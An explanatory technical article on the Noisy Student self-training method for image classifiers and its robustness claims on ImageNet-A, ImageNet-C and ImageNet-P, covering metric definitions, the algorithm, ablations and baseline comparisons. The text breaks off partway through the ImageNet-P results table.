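# Noisy Student, Big Transfer and the first industry robustness claims on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C

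## The two test sets and how they produce a score

Noisy Student is a method for training image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. Researchers at Google announced it in November 2019. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reports in its abstract that the method raised top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet-A test set from 61.0% to 83.7%, cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 45.7 to 28.3, and cut the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 27.8 to 12.2. The first figure in each pair is from the previous record holder, a Facebook network trained first on Instagram photographs.

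University researchers built all three test sets to measure how much accuracy a classifier keeps on pictures unlike its training pictures. The ImageNet-A score is the percentage of correct answers on photographs that the test set's makers kept because an ordinary classifier got them wrong. The other two scores are ratios of a model's errors to those of a network from 2012, so lower is better.

### ImageNet, accuracy and distribution shift

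Most of this research is based on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photos that people labelled by hand in more than 20,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). From 2010, a yearly contest called the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge used a part of it with 1,000 categories, or classes. More than fifty institutions took part (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). In papers on image classification, "ImageNet" usually refers to this smaller set, which has about 1.3 million labelled training images and 50,000 validation images that researchers hold back for scoring.

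Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is the labelled class. The ImageNet contest ranked entrants by top-5 error, the share of images whose label is not among the model's five best guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's top-5 error is about 5%.

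High accuracy on the validation images may not carry over to other images, because the validation images were collected in the same way as the training images. A classifier can do well on both by using cues that happen to hold throughout the collection. For example, cows tend to stand on green pasture, so a network may learn to label a picture "cow" largely from the grass, a cue that is missing when the cow is on a beach. Researchers call any systematic difference between the training and test images a distribution shift, and they call a model robust if its accuracy holds up under such a shift.

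In its older, narrower sense in machine learning, robustness means resistance to attackers. An attacker makes an adversarial example by calculating a very slight change to an image that causes a particular classifier to get it wrong. Adversarial robustness measures the worst case, which is accuracy under the most damaging small change available. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P instead measure average-case performance on distortions that aren't designed against any particular model.

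### ImageNet-C: corrupted copies of ordinary photos

Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University released ImageNet-C in July 2018 with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. That paper also included a set of icons for testing classifiers on new styles of known objects. Later work cites the March 2019 version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which replaced the icons with ImageNet-P.

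ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to each ImageNet validation image at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted copies of every image and 3.75 million test images in total. The mildest level can be hard to notice, and the harshest can wipe out most of the picture. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image, so no two photos have the same fog. The table lists AlexNet's error rate under each corruption, averaged over the five severities. Its error rate on clean images was 43.5%.

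| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6% |
| Noise | Shot noise | Grain from the discrete nature of light | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus | A picture out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Frosted glass | A view through a frosted window | 82.6% |
| Blur | Motion | A fast-moving camera | 78.6% |
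| Blur | Zoom | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | Changing light and object colour | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic | Small regions stretched or squeezed | 64.6% |
| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution image | 71.8% |
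| Digital | JPEG | Lossy file compression | 60.7% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, because a model that has already seen them will look more robust than it is, and asked anyone who did so to report it. They allowed training with other distortions and with the usual cropping and mirroring of images. They also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

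A plain average of the errors would let the hardest corruptions dominate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error first. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the model's top-1 error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) for that corruption is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Suppose there were only two corruptions. On fog the model's error, averaged over severities, is 30% against AlexNet's 80%, and on JPEG compression it is 20% against AlexNet's 50%. The corruption errors are 30/80 = 37.5 and 20/50 = 40, and the mCE is their mean, 38.75. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Nothing stops a network from doing worse than that, and the small network SqueezeNet scored 104.4 even though its error on clean images was slightly lower than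 AlexNet's.

AlexNet's errors in the table average 78.9%, so an mCE of 28.3 means that the model misclassifies roughly 22% of the corrupted images, not 28.3%. The fall from an mCE of 45.7 is a fall from an error of roughly 36%. This conversion is approximate, because an average of ratios differs a little from a ratio of averages, but it is close. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7, which converts to an error of about 60.5%. Xie and colleagues calculate its average accuracy on ImageNet-C as 39.0%, an error of 61%.

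Because the score divides the error on each corruption by AlexNet's error, one percentage point of error on brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, adds about 1.6 times as much to the score as one point on impulse noise, where it is 92.3%. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, and a different one would change how much each corruption counts.

The choice of corruptions matters more. Hendrycks and Dietterich's general definition of corruption robustness is expected accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. The mCE gives all 15 the same weight, so frost on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression, though a picture on the web is far more likely to have been JPEG-compressed. Some of the 15 also resemble one another. In the terms of *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), two corruptions overlap when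 networks that withstand one also tend to withstand the other, and the quality of a robustness estimate depends heavily on which corruptions go into it. If a network has a corruption error of 80 on every corruption and a new training method halves its error on JPEG compression alone, the mCE drops to 77.3. If the method deals with noise in general and halves the error on all three noise corruptions, the mCE drops to 72, three times as far, for what may be a single improvement.

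### Relative mCE

A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photos will usually make fewer on foggy ones too, and its mCE will fall even if fog does it just as much harm as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich added a measure that subtracts the clean error:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

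Relative mCE measures how much corruption raises a network's error, as a percentage of how much it raises AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. In the two-corruption example, suppose the model's clean error is 10% and AlexNet's is 40%. Fog raises the model's error by 20 points and AlexNet's by 40, which gives 50. JPEG compression raises each by 10 points, which gives 100. The relative mCE is 75, which makes the model look much worse than its mCE of 38.75 on the same images.

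Real networks show the same gap. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is a clear improvement on AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. The difference is plainest for JPEG compression. ResNet-50 gets about 47% of the compressed images wrong and AlexNet 60.7%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 77. But compression raises ResNet-50's error by about 23 points from a clean 23.9%, and AlexNet's by only 17, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 132. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the gain in mCE. Larger networks of the period did better on both measures. For example, a ResNeXt-101, a wider relative of ResNet, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

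Relative mCE can make a poor classifier look robust. A classifier that errs on 90% of clean images and 90% of corrupted ones gets a perfect score of zero, because corruption doesn't raise its error rate. The two measures make sense only when read together with the clean error. Xie and colleagues report mCE but not relative mCE.

### ImageNet-P and the mean flip rate

ImageNet-P, also by Hendrycks and Dietterich, tests whether a model's prediction stays the same under small image changes that should not affect it. They generated sequences of more than 30 frames from each validation image, with a small change building up over the sequence. For example, the image may shift sideways one pixel at a time or tilt slightly further with each frame. The ten perturbations are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale.

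The flip probability is how often the model's top prediction changes from one frame to the next or, for the two noise types, from the clean image to a noisy frame. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the ratio of the model's flip probability to AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations and expressed as a percentage.

For example, when the scale of the picture changes, the first guess of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, flips in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. AlexNet's flips in 23.5%, which gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66 on that perturbation. An mFR of 12.2 means that the model's guesses flip about an eighth as often as AlexNet's. The calculation does not use the correct label, so a program that gave every image the same label would score zero, the best possible mark. The flip rate therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it.

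### ImageNet-A: photos that a classifier got wrong

ImageNet-A, released in July 2019, four months before Google's announcement, is a set of unaltered photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) named the dataset after adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered so that a classifier confidently gives a wrong answer. They selected photographs that produce the same result without alteration. Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song were at Berkeley, Kevin Zhao was at the University of Washington and Steven Basart was at the University of Chicago.

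They began by choosing 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion among them would be an egregious error, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also avoided rare classes, classes whose objects had changed a lot since 2012 (such as "iPod"), classes that often serve as backdrops (such as "valley"), and groups of classes that tend to appear in the same photo (such as "bee" and "honeycomb").

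Next they downloaded photos of the 200 classes from sources including the photo site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, where users post and identify pictures of wildlife. They used the labels and tags that users had attached to determine roughly what each photo showed. ImageNet's own test images would not have been enough, because filtering would have left some classes with none.

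The team filtered the photos with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One was then trained further on only the 200 classes, while the other kept all 1,000 outputs, of which the team used 200. Each network classified ten crops of every photo, and the team deleted the photo if either network classified any crop correctly. They also deleted it if either network gave the right class a confidence above 15%, which removed near misses. For example, a photo of a Persian cat would be deleted if a network gave "lynx" 45% and "Persian cat" 40%.

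Some confusions, such as the one between Persian cat and lynx, turned up far too often, so the team allowed each confusion at most 15 images on a shortlist. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear, valid pictures from the shortlist by hand, keeping only those that showed a single class. Of the 81,413 dragonfly photos the team downloaded, 8,925 passed the filter and 1,452 made the shortlist, and the students picked 80. The finished test has 7,500 images across 200 classes.

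A standard ImageNet classifier produces a number for each of its 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-A contains only 200 of them, so the evaluator discards the other 800 numbers. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) describes those outputs as "effectively zeroed out". The model's answer is the class with the highest number among the remaining 200. This makes the test a little easier than a full 1,000-way choice, because the model cannot wrongly pick one of the excluded classes.

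Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on standard ImageNet photos of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch reached 2.17%. The score is this low because of how the photos were filtered. The team used two ResNet-50s as the filter and discarded every photo those networks classified correctly, so the two networks score at or near zero. A newly trained ResNet-50 starts from different random weights, but it has the same design and training images, so it repeats most of their mistakes.

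The filter does not guarantee that other networks or people will fail on these photos. Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy of their own graduate students at about 90%. Other networks mostly do badly. AlexNet scored 1.77%, DenseNet-121, which is wired differently from ResNet, scored 2.16%, and the much larger ResNet-152 scored 6.05%. A later revision of the paper added DeiT, a vision transformer, which is a newer design without the convolutions that the other networks use. Its largest version scored 28.2%. The team takes the low scores as evidence that networks share weaknesses, and that the filter has removed pictures a model can classify from spurious cues such as a typical background. When they trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%.

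### What filtering does to a comparison

Adversarial filtering selects test images that one model gets wrong. This makes that model look bad however good it is, and it can make a second model look good just because it is a different model. For example, suppose models X and Y each classify 80% of 1,000 photos correctly, and Y also fails on 70% of the 200 photos that X gets wrong. On those 200 photos, X scores 0% and Y scores 30%.

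| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 740 | 60 |
| X wrong | 60 | 140 |

X scores 0% by construction on a test built from its own 200 mistakes. Y gets 60 of the 200 right and scores 30%. On this test alone, Y would look far more robust than X, although the two are equally accurate on the full set of photos and neither is more robust. A test built from Y's mistakes would reverse the scores, with Y at 0% and X at 30%.

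For any model other than X, the filtered test measures the share of X's mistakes that the model avoids. That share depends on how good the model is and on how closely its mistakes resemble X's. If Y's mistakes were unrelated to X's, Y would fail on only 20% of the filtered photos, the same rate as on ordinary photos, and would score 80%. So two models with the same accuracy on ordinary photos can score 50 points apart on the filtered ones, purely because one makes mistakes more like X's.

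The low scores of other networks on ImageNet-A are harder to explain this way. AlexNet is an older and cruder design than ResNet-50, and it gets more than half of ImageNet's ordinary validation images right. If its mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should have scored somewhere near that level on ImageNet-A, but it scored 1.77%. The photos may be hard for networks in general, as Hendrycks and colleagues hold, or networks trained on the same 1.3 million images may make much the same mistakes, or both. The test alone does not separate these explanations.

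Google's headline comparison sets Noisy Student's 83.7% on ImageNet-A against 61.0% for the Facebook network. ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so much of the gap between either network and a ResNet-50 at 2% is there by design. Neither network was used to filter the images, so the gap of nearly 23 points between them was not built in the same way. Part of it could still come from how far each network's mistakes happen to coincide with ResNet-50's, and accuracy on ImageNet-A cannot show how large that part is.

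## How Noisy Student training works

Noisy Student takes most of its training labels from another neural network, whereas the Facebook network that held the earlier records learned from Instagram photos, with users' hashtags as the labels. Google's researchers first trained a network called the teacher on ImageNet's labelled photos. They used the teacher to label a much larger collection of photos, then trained another network, the student, on both sets together. Researchers call labels assigned by a model pseudo labels, and they call training on them in this way self-training. The oldest work on self-training that Xie and colleagues cite dates from 1965.

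Xie and colleagues changed the usual self-training recipe in two ways. They made the student at least as large as the teacher, and they added random noise while the student trained, which gives the method its name. They wanted the student to do better than its teacher, whereas knowledge distillation usually trains a smaller student to do nearly as well as its teacher with less compute.

### The algorithm

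The inputs are $n$ labelled images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $m$ unlabelled images $\tilde{x}_i$. The network's output on image $x$ is $f(x, \theta)$, a list of probabilities, one for each class. Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The superscript "noised" means the noise is switched on.

**Step 1.** Train a teacher on the labelled images, by finding the weights $\theta^t$ that minimise

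$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(y_i, f^{\text{noised}}(x_i, \theta^t)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For a label $y$ and predicted probabilities $q$ it is

$$\ell(y, q) = -\sum_k y_k \log q_k$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. A human label puts 1 on the right class and 0 on all the others, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

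**Step 2.** Run the finished teacher, with weights $\theta^t_*$, on the unlabelled images:

$$\tilde{y}_i = f(\tilde{x}_i, \theta^t_*)$$

The noise is off in this step and the images are undistorted, so that the pseudo labels are as accurate as possible.

**Step 3.** Train an equal or larger student on both sets of images with the noise on, by finding the weights $\theta^s$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(y_i, f^{\text{noised}}(x_i, \theta^s)\right) + \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(\tilde{y}_i, f^{\text{noised}}(\tilde{x}_i, \theta^s)\right)$$

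**Step 4.** Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

The formula in step 3 averages the loss over labelled and unlabelled images separately, which gives the two sets equal weight. Xie and colleagues describe their training a little differently, with both kinds of image in one batch and the loss averaged over the whole batch. They trained their largest models with 14 or 28 unlabelled images for every labelled one. If that description is literal, the pseudo labels had 93% to 97% of the weight.

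In many earlier methods, the network produces its own targets while it is still training. Xie and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that these methods worked less well on ImageNet. Early in training, the network is inaccurate and spreads its probabilities over many classes, and training it to match its own predictions tends to keep them spread. A separate teacher already trained on ImageNet does not have this problem.

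A pseudo label can be soft or hard. A soft label gives the teacher's probability for every class, for example 0.7 for "dragonfly" and 0.2 for "damselfly". A hard label gives 1 to the teacher's top class, here "dragonfly", and 0 to all others. To compare them, Xie and colleagues sorted unlabelled images by the teacher's confidence and trained small students on images from each confidence band. Both kinds of label helped when the teacher was confident. On low-confidence images, many of which fit no ImageNet class, hard labels could make the student worse, while soft labels did not. With a larger teacher, hard labels did as well or slightly better, so the choice may depend on the case. The main results use soft labels.

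### JFT-300M and the filter

The unlabelled images came from JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million web images. Xie and colleagues ignored JFT's labels, which are automatic and noisy, whereas Big Transfer, a Google project from the same months, trained on them. Xie's team first removed any image that also appears in ImageNet's validation set, because training on those images would inflate the student's score.

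Most of JFT is of little direct use for ImageNet because a large fraction of its images belong to none of the 1,000 classes. To find the useful ones, the team trained EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet and used it to predict a class for every JFT image. EfficientNet is a family of networks that Google published earlier in 2019, ranging from B0, with 5.3 million weights, to B7, with 66 million. The team kept an image only if B0's confidence in the predicted class was above 0.3. They then took at most 130,000 images from each class, starting with those with the highest confidence.

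Where a class had fewer than 130,000 images left, the team duplicated some at random to reach that number, because the classes in ImageNet are also roughly balanced. The resulting set has 130 million images, 100 times the size of the labelled set, and 81 million of them are unique. The paper's abstract gives the number of unlabelled images as 300 million, which is the size of the collection before filtering. The student trained on about 27% of that collection.

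Balancing the classes mattered only for small networks. Without it, a B0 student's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 77.6%, while a B3 student's did not fall. Xie and colleagues say they did not tune the confidence cutoff or the limit on images per class much, because the method is not sensitive to them.

B0 was trained on ImageNet, so the filter kept only images that an ImageNet classifier already recognised with some confidence. The 0.3 threshold is lenient, though, and lets through many images that B0 probably labelled wrongly. The student trains on pseudo labels from the teacher, a far more accurate network, rather than on B0's labels.

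### Three kinds of noise

RandAugment distorts each training image with operations picked at random from a list of 14 and applied at a fixed strength. Nine of the operations change the colours or sharpness, for example by inverting the colours or reducing the number of colour levels. The other five rotate, shear or shift the image. Xie and colleagues applied two operations per image at magnitude 27, which is a strong setting; for a ResNet-50 they used magnitude 9. Two of the operations, brightness and contrast, resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C.

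The other two kinds of noise disturb the network itself. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step. Xie and colleagues used it on the final layer at a rate of 0.5, so it zeroes about half of the values there. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random. It keeps the last layer with probability 0.8, and this probability rises linearly towards 1 for earlier layers, so it keeps a layer halfway through about 90% of the time.

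The distortions and the random deletions should help for different reasons. The teacher labels the clean picture and the student has to reproduce that label from a distorted one, so the student learns that rotating or darkening a picture does not change what it shows. Dropout and stochastic depth make each training step use a slightly different, reduced version of the student. The teacher labels pictures with both switched off, so it behaves roughly like an average of many reduced networks. Such an average is usually more accurate than any single network, so the student is trained to match a stronger model than itself.

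### Why a student without noise has nothing to learn

A student that trains on soft labels from a teacher of the same design could end up as an exact copy of it. Training adjusts a network by following the slope of the loss. For cross entropy, the slope with respect to the network's raw score $z_k$ for class $k$ has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \tilde{y}_k$$

where $q_k$ is the student's probability for that class and $\tilde{y}_k$ is the teacher's. If the student gives every class the same probability as the teacher, every slope is zero and the pseudo labels stop changing the student.

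With noise, the student's predictions no longer match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "dragonfly" a probability of 0.7 on a clean photo. Even if the student has identical weights, it receives a rotated and darkened copy of the photo while half of its final layer is switched off, and it gives "dragonfly" 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is now −0.2, so the next training step raises the score. To match the teacher's answers on clean pictures, the student has to become better at distorted pictures than the teacher was.

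Xie and colleagues instead say that the loss on the unlabelled images would be zero for an exact copy of the teacher. That is true of a hard label that the student matches with full confidence. With a soft label, the smallest possible loss is the label's entropy, which is above zero, but the slope is zero at that minimum, so the conclusion still holds.

The argument applies only to a student that has already become a copy of its teacher. A student that starts from random weights can learn a lot from the pseudo labels before it reaches that point, and the labelled images also influence it throughout training. The argument therefore can't establish how much noise helps in practice, so Xie and colleagues tested it experimentally.

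### Removing the noise

An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient of a method to see how much it contributes. For the noise ablation, Xie and colleagues used EfficientNet-B5, with 30 million weights, as both teacher and student. They removed noise from the unlabelled images but kept it on the labelled ones, because noise also keeps a network from memorising its labelled images, and losing that benefit would have confused the result. They ran each experiment for a single round with equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images per batch, once with 1.3 million unlabelled images and standard mild distortions (shifting and mirroring), and once with the full 130 million and RandAugment.

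| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Full Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without image distortions | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any of the three kinds of noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise also on for the teacher's labelling | 83.7% | 84.4% |

With the small unlabelled set, the student trained without noise did no better than its teacher, as expected from the argument about copying. With the large set it gained 0.3 points, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the randomness of training, since each step uses a random batch of images. The full method gained 1.1 points, so noise accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in this experiment. The earlier conference version of the paper reports the full method's accuracy as 84.9% rather than 85.1%, which would lower that share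 to about two thirds.

Xie and colleagues tested whether noise helps only by stopping the student from memorising the pseudo labels. They looked at the training loss, which falls very low when a network memorises its data. Without noise, the loss fell a lot on the labelled images but less on the 130 million unlabelled images, so they concluded that the network was not memorising the unlabelled images. Removing the distortions lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and removing dropout and stochastic depth as well lowered it by another 0.3. The team did not remove dropout or stochastic depth alone, so the experiment is less informative about the effect of each.

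### Three rounds of EfficientNet-L2

For the record attempt, the team needed a larger network than B7, so they built EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million weights. It is 2.15 times as wide as B7 and 1.7 times as deep. Training time grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and image size, so they trained it on images 475 pixels across, compared with 600 for B7. Together, these changes make training take about five times as long as B7's, which is the figure Xie and colleagues give.

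The first teacher was an EfficientNet-B7 trained only on labelled images, a network that scores 85.0% on ImageNet. Three rounds followed.

| Round | Teacher | Student | Unlabelled images per labelled image | Student's top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-L2 | 14 | 87.6% |
| 2 | L2 from round 1 | EfficientNet-L2 | 14 | 88.1% |
| 3 | L2 from round 2 | EfficientNet-L2 | 28 | 88.4% |

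An L2 trained only on the labelled images reached 85.5%. The larger network therefore accounts for 0.5 of the 3.4 points between B7 and the final model, and Noisy Student training accounts for the other 2.9. Most of those 2.9 points came from the first round.

The third round's gain of 0.3 points, or about 150 of the 50,000 validation images, could come from the new teacher or the new ratio of unlabelled to labelled images, because the team changed both at once. Another of their experiments suggests that the ratio was important. An L2 student of an 87.4% L2 teacher stayed at 87.4% with three unlabelled images per labelled one, and reached 87.9% with six. A much smaller B4 student gained nothing from a higher ratio. The ratio determines how often the student goes through the unlabelled images, because training lasts for 350 passes through the 1.3 million labelled ones. At 14 to 1, the student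 makes about 49 passes through the 130 million pseudo-labelled images, and at 28 to 1 about 98.

One round of training L2, with 14 unlabelled images for every labelled one, took six days on a Cloud TPU v3 Pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips with 2,048 cores, or about 295,000 core-hours. Three rounds on the same machine would take at least 18 days, and probably more, since the last round used twice as many unlabelled images per step. After the main training, the team froze the network's early layers and trained the rest for another 1.5 passes through larger, undistorted labelled images. They tested the final network on ordinary ImageNet with images 800 pixels across.

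Each student started from random weights. Starting from the teacher's weights would have saved training time, but Xie and colleagues found that it can slightly lower accuracy. A B0 student that started as a copy of its teacher reached 77.7% after 140 epochs, against 77.9% for one trained from scratch for 350. A B7 student that started as a copy got stuck at its teacher's 86.4%, while one trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

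### Teachers, students and the amount of data

The paper's appendix reports eight more ablations, most of them on the smaller EfficientNets. In one, a better teacher helped students of every size from B0 to B7. Students trained on images labeled by the finished L2 scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than students whose teacher was their own size. The B4 student reached 85.3%, although it has fewer weights than a ResNet-50.

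Xie and colleagues also report that a larger student does better than one the size of its teacher. With a B0 teacher, a B0 student reached 77.9% and a B1 student 79.5%. Most of that difference does not depend on pseudo labels, since B1 scores 79.2% when trained on labelled images alone. Similarly, a B3 student of a B2 teacher reached 82.0%, compared with 81.7% for B3 alone. A B5 student of a B4 teacher gained 0.7 points over B5 alone, so the benefit may grow with model size.

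The appendix also concludes that a large amount of unlabelled data is necessary, but in its experiment B4 students gained almost as much from 8 million images as from 130 million. Xie and colleagues trained the students on random samples of the 130 million images. Accuracy was 83.9% with a sixteenth of the images (about 8 million), 84.0% with all of them and 83.2% with none. The gain shrank with smaller samples, to 0.2 points with a 128th of the images (about a million). They note that a larger network might benefit from more images, but they did not run the test on L2.

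Training on labelled and pseudo-labelled images together also mattered. An earlier Facebook method had trained a network on pseudo-labelled images first and labelled ones afterwards. When Xie and colleagues tried that order with a B3, it reached 81.7%, the same as with labelled images alone, while joint training reached 82.1%. After the pseudo-labelled stage, the network had scored 76.5%, which they take as a sign that the filtered JFT images are still very different from ImageNet's.

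Noisy Student training also works with architectures other than EfficientNet, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.6% to 78.9%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised an EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 98.1% to 98.6%.

### The repeat on public images

Researchers outside Google cannot repeat the main experiment because they cannot get JFT. Xie and colleagues therefore reran the smaller models with YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million Flickr photos and videos, using the same settings and filter. Only 34 million images passed the filter, compared with 81 million from JFT. The team duplicated the YFCC100M images to reach 130 million.

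| Model | Labelled images only | With YFCC100M | With JFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 84.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 85.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |

From B1 to B7, the students trained on public images came within 0.1 to 0.3 points of the JFT students. For B0, the published accuracy is 79.9% for the YFCC100M student and 78.1% for the JFT student, but the YFCC100M figures are identical to those for B1 and are probably a copying error. Xie and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the smaller number of public images. The experiment is good evidence that the accuracy gain does not depend on anything peculiar to Google's collection. It covered only one round on models up to B7, so it does not show whether L2 would have reached 88.4% with public images.

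### What the ablations leave open

All of these experiments measure ordinary accuracy, on ImageNet's validation images or, for the house numbers, on SVHN. Xie and colleagues report ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores for only two of the networks they trained, the final Noisy Student model and the L2 that learned from labelled images alone. Unlike that L2, the final model had 81 million more photos, pseudo labels from a strong teacher, noise on those photos and three rounds of training. The paper gives no robustness score for a student without noise, for the student after round 1, or for any student trained on the YFCC100M images, so it does not show which difference produced the robustness gains.

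Noise is a plausible cause of the robustness gain, because it trains the student to give the same answer when a picture changes. But the distortions alone cannot explain the gap between the two L2 models, because the one trained only on labelled images also used RandAugment. The ablations measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show how much each ingredient contributed to robustness. Noisy Student training raised L2's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points and its ImageNet-A accuracy by 34, and an ingredient that adds a few tenths of a point to ordinary accuracy could account for much or little of the ImageNet-A gain.

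## The Noisy Student results and the baselines they were compared with

Xie and colleagues listed the scores of their two L2 networks, the final Noisy Student model and one trained only on labelled images (the supervised L2), alongside scores that other researchers had published. All three robustness claims in the abstract use the published scores of Facebook's ResNeXt-101 WSL as the baseline. WSL stands for weakly supervised learning, and this model learned from the hashtags on Instagram photos. The size of each claimed gain depends on the baseline score, which for ImageNet-A changed between November 2019 and January 2020.

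### The scores on the three test sets

These are the ImageNet-A scores in the January 2020 version of the paper.

| Network | Images beyond ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | None | 4.7% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | None | 5.9% | – |
| ResNet-152 | None | 6.1% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | None | 7.3% | – |
| DPN-98 | None | 9.4% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) with squeeze-and-excitation | None | 14.2% | – |
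| ResNeXt-101 WSL | Instagram | 61.0% | – |
| Supervised L2 | None | 49.6% | 78.6% |
| Noisy Student (L2) | JFT | 83.7% | 95.2% |

A ResNeXt processes an image along many parallel branches. In a label such as 32x4d, 32 is the number of branches and 4 is the width of each. Squeeze-and-excitation is an add-on that helps a network combine information from across the image.

The first six scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that training methods designed for robustness barely helped. They tried several on a ResNeXt-50, a smaller network. The most effective was adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm alters the training images. It raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 1.31% to 2.69% but cut accuracy on ordinary photos of the same 200 classes from 89.22% to 81.88%.

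The supervised L2 was trained on the same 1.3 million labelled photos as those six networks and scored 49.6%, about three and a half times the best score among them. So a large part of the gap between the early networks and Noisy Student did not come from Noisy Student training.

For ImageNet-C, the comparison covers two sizes of image file, because the test's makers released it at 224 and at 299 pixels.

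| Network | mCE, 224-pixel files | mCE, 299-pixel files | Top-1 accuracy, 224-pixel files | Top-1 accuracy, 299-pixel files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | – | 39.0% | – |
| SIN | 69.3 | – | 45.2% | – |
| Patch Gaussian | – | 60.4 | – | 52.3% |
| ResNeXt-101 WSL | 45.7 | – | – | – |
| Supervised L2 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 62.6% | 66.6% |
| Noisy Student (L2) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 76.5% | 77.8% |

Stylized ImageNet (SIN) and Patch Gaussian are training methods intended to make networks more robust. SIN gives the training photos the textures of artworks, so the network has to rely less on texture. Patch Gaussian adds noise to patches of the training images.

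The ImageNet-P scores are laid out in the same way.

| Network | mFR, 224-pixel files | mFR, 299-pixel files | Top-1 accuracy, 224-pixel files | Top-1 accuracy, 299-pixel files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| Low Pass Filter Pooling | 51.2 | – | – | – |
| ResNeXt-101 WSL | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| Supervised L2 | 27.2 | 23.7 | 80.4% | 81.6% |
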